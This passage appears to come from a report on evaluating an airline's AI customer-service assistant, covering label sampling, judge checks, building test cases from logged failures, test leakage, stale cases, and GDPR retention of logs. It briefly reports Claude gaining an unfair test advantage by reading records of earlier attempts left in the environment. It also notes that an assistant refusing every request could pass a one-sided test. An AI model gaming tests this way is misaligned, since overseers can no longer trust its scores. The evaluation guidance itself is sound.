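**Random sample.** The airline labels 350 random conversations to estimate its overall rate of correct answers. A second specialist independently labels 50 of them to measure how often specialists agree. If 90% of answers are correct, the margin of error is about 3.1 points. Using all 1,000 labels on separate random conversations would reduce it only to 1.9 points, so the airline loses little precision by using the other 600 elsewhere. If the judges score the same 350 conversations, the airline can also use these labels to correct the judges' rates.

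**Rare, high-harm cases.** If one conversation in 500 leaves a passenger without a valid ticket, a random sample of 350 has about a 50% chance of containing no such conversation. The airline therefore labels 200 conversations that a program, judge or complaint has flagged. If 30% of these flags are correct, it finds 60 failures to fix and turn into tests. It spends the other 50 labels on unflagged conversations in which the assistant cancelled, refunded or rebooked something, to look for failures that the flags miss. GitHub similarly sends uncertain and high-impact cases to people and also samples cases in which the judge was confident.

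**Judge checks.** *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100–200 labels for each type of failure that a judge has to detect. It recommends putting 10–20% of these in the judge's prompt as examples, using 40–45% to improve the judge, and keeping the rest for one final test. The two larger groups should each contain at least 30 failures where possible. If 5% of answers had the failure, finding 60 would take about 1,200 random labels, so the airline has to over-sample flagged answers and weight the results. At 200 labels each, five judges would use up the quarterly budget. The airline should therefore use programs instead of judges where it can and check one judge each quarter, starting with the one that affects the most important decision.

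**New topics.** Questions about a new fare or a changed baggage rule may be too rare to appear in the random sample. The airline gives three such topics 50 labels each. If a fault affects 5% of answers on a topic, 50 randomly chosen answers will include at least one with the fault 92% of the time. In a quarter without new topics, these labels can go to the random sample.

The overall rate should come from the random sample alone, unless the airline weights the other labels by their chance of selection.

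### From a logged failure to a test case

Suppose the nightly program finds the basic economy ticket that the assistant moved to Saturday. The airline can turn this failure into a test case as follows:

1. A fares specialist confirms the breach, and staff contact the passenger.
2. An engineer looks for the cause. GitHub sorts errors by whether they came from the model, prompt, input, surrounding software, dataset or label. Here, the assistant never looked up the fare class.
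3. The engineer saves the request, the booking as it stood, the policy then in force and the tool results, and replaces the passenger's personal details.
4. The specialist writes down the correct result: the booking stays unchanged, and the reply explains why and offers the price of a new ticket.
5. The team adds a matching case in which the passenger has a flexible ticket and the assistant should make the change.
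6. The team checks that the current assistant fails the first case and that a correct answer written by hand passes each one.
7. Engineers make one change to the assistant and rerun the whole test set.
8. After the release, the nightly program shows whether the breaches have stopped.

Without the flexible ticket in step 5, an assistant that refused every request would pass. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in Claude. A model tested only on questions that need a search may learn to search for almost everything, so the team also included questions Claude should answer from memory.

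Step 7 allows only one change because a new prompt and a new model could have opposite effects. GitHub tested prompt revisions and model upgrades separately before combining them, and recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and system settings for every run.

### Past failures, leaks and expired labels

A test set built this way contains only failures that someone has already found. An assistant could pass every case while giving wrong answers about a fare introduced last week. hamel.dev advises including some random conversations in every batch that people review, because a classifier tends to select the kinds of problems it can already detect.

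Test cases can also leak into the assistant's training. If the airline trains its assistant on logged conversations, the request about Saturday may end up in both the training data and the test set, and the assistant could then pass by remembering the answer. The airline should set test conversations aside before anyone selects training data, and remove close copies of them from the training data. Leaks can also happen during a test. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records of earlier attempts left in the test environment.

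A subtler leak occurs when engineers choose prompts by their test scores. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true pass rate of 80%, and the team tests them all on 100 cases. If their results varied independently, the best would score about 87% by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on a second set of cases, unused until then, would give an unbiased estimate of its true pass rate.

Test cases, like other labels, expire when the policy or the facts change. tianpan.co's *The Eval That Quietly Went Stale* (2026) recommends recording when each case was created and when a person last confirmed that it was still valid. Running the case doesn't count as confirmation. Someone will notice an outdated case if it fails, but people may not notice for years if it passes.

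When a rule changes, the airline can write a new answer for each case that depends on it, or retire the case. It can also keep a case with its old answer if the test gives the assistant the old policy to read, because the case still tests whether the assistant follows written rules. At two minutes per case, a specialist could review 200 cases in less than seven hours.

Sources differ on what to do with cases that the assistant always passes. Microsoft's *Track quality over time* says that such a test no longer measures a meaningful risk and needs refreshing. Anthropic moves mastered tasks into a separate regression set, where a pass rate near 100% is normal and any fall is a warning. The airline can decide based on the cost of each test. It can keep running old cases indefinitely if a program can check them cheaply, but it should retire expensive judged cases unless the failure would be serious.

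When the test set changes, new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. The airline can run the current assistant on both the old and new sets to tell whether a score changed because of the test or the assistant. The airline also needs its own copy of the test cases, because a hosted platform can close. OpenAI made its Evals platform read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled it to close on 30 November.

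### What to record for later scoring

To be able to label old conversations, the airline should keep these records from the start:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt and settings | Tracing a failure to a particular version |
| Policy version and temporary exceptions | Judging an action by the rules then in force |
| Text of the retrieved documents | Measuring groundedness |
| Tool calls and their full results | Finding out what the assistant knew when it acted |
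| Fare class, and the booking before and after | Checking whether the airline allowed the change and whether it happened |
| Chance of selection for labelling | Weighting the label correctly |
| Later events, such as refusal at the gate | Finding out whether the answer helped |

The airline can store each version of a help page once and log the version's identifier with each conversation, rather than copying the whole page into each one. Later events are harder to collect because they come from other systems, and the airline has to match them to the conversation by booking reference.

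### Consent, retention and missing customers

Most of these records contain personal data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the airline to have a legal basis for using them. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which applies only if the use is necessary and customers' rights don't outweigh the airline's interest. An opinion by the EDPB (2024), the board of EU data protection regulators, covers how organisations can show that legitimate interest is appropriate when they develop or deploy AI models.

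In its guidance on AI development, the French regulator CNIL is more specific. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* lists improving a product and offering a chatbot among the interests that may count as legitimate, if they are lawful, clearly defined and real. Keeping every log in case it proves useful would be hard to justify under these conditions. CNIL's *AI system development* tells organisations to define their purpose at the start, so that they don't store data they don't need. The airline could check its logs against its list of metrics and delete any field that no metric uses.

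The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for keeping logs, but organisations can't keep personal data for longer than their purpose requires. This can conflict with evaluation. If the airline deletes conversations after 30 days and a passenger is refused at the gate three months after changing a ticket, nobody can connect the refusal to the assistant's answer. The airline could keep the fare class, the action and the verdict until after the flight, and delete the conversation text earlier.

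Redaction helps, but tools can miss personal details or remove facts the answer depends on. If a tool deletes all the dates, a specialist can't tell whether the passenger asked for the change in time. Moving every date by the same number of weeks preserves the order of events and the days of the week. hamel.dev recommends checking that edited conversations still show the behaviour under test, and using invented conversations only as a last resort.

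Redacted text is still personal data if the airline can link it back to a passenger. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* notes that people have rights to access, correct and delete their data and to object to its use. Each test case should therefore have an identifier that lets the airline find and remove it on request.

EU data protection law may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying it, which they must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes), according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. PPC Land reports that the EDPB also finalised guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, which matter to any operator that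 hopes to keep redacted logs indefinitely.

Customers who object to the use of their conversations will be missing from the sample. Suppose 20% object, and 90% of answers to the remaining customers are correct. The overall rate could be anywhere from 72%, if every answer to the objectors was wrong, to 92%, if every one was right. If only 5% object, the range is 85.5% to 90.5%. Labelling more of the remaining customers' conversations wouldn't narrow either range. The airline could ask some of the objectors to share a single conversation, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

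Customers who telephone or give up before opening the chat are missing too. The airline can look for their problems in call records and complaints, subject to the same privacy rules. For a fare that goes on sale next month, staff can write test requests in advance. These can reveal faults but not how common the faults will be, so the airline should start labelling real conversations about the fare as soon as they occur.
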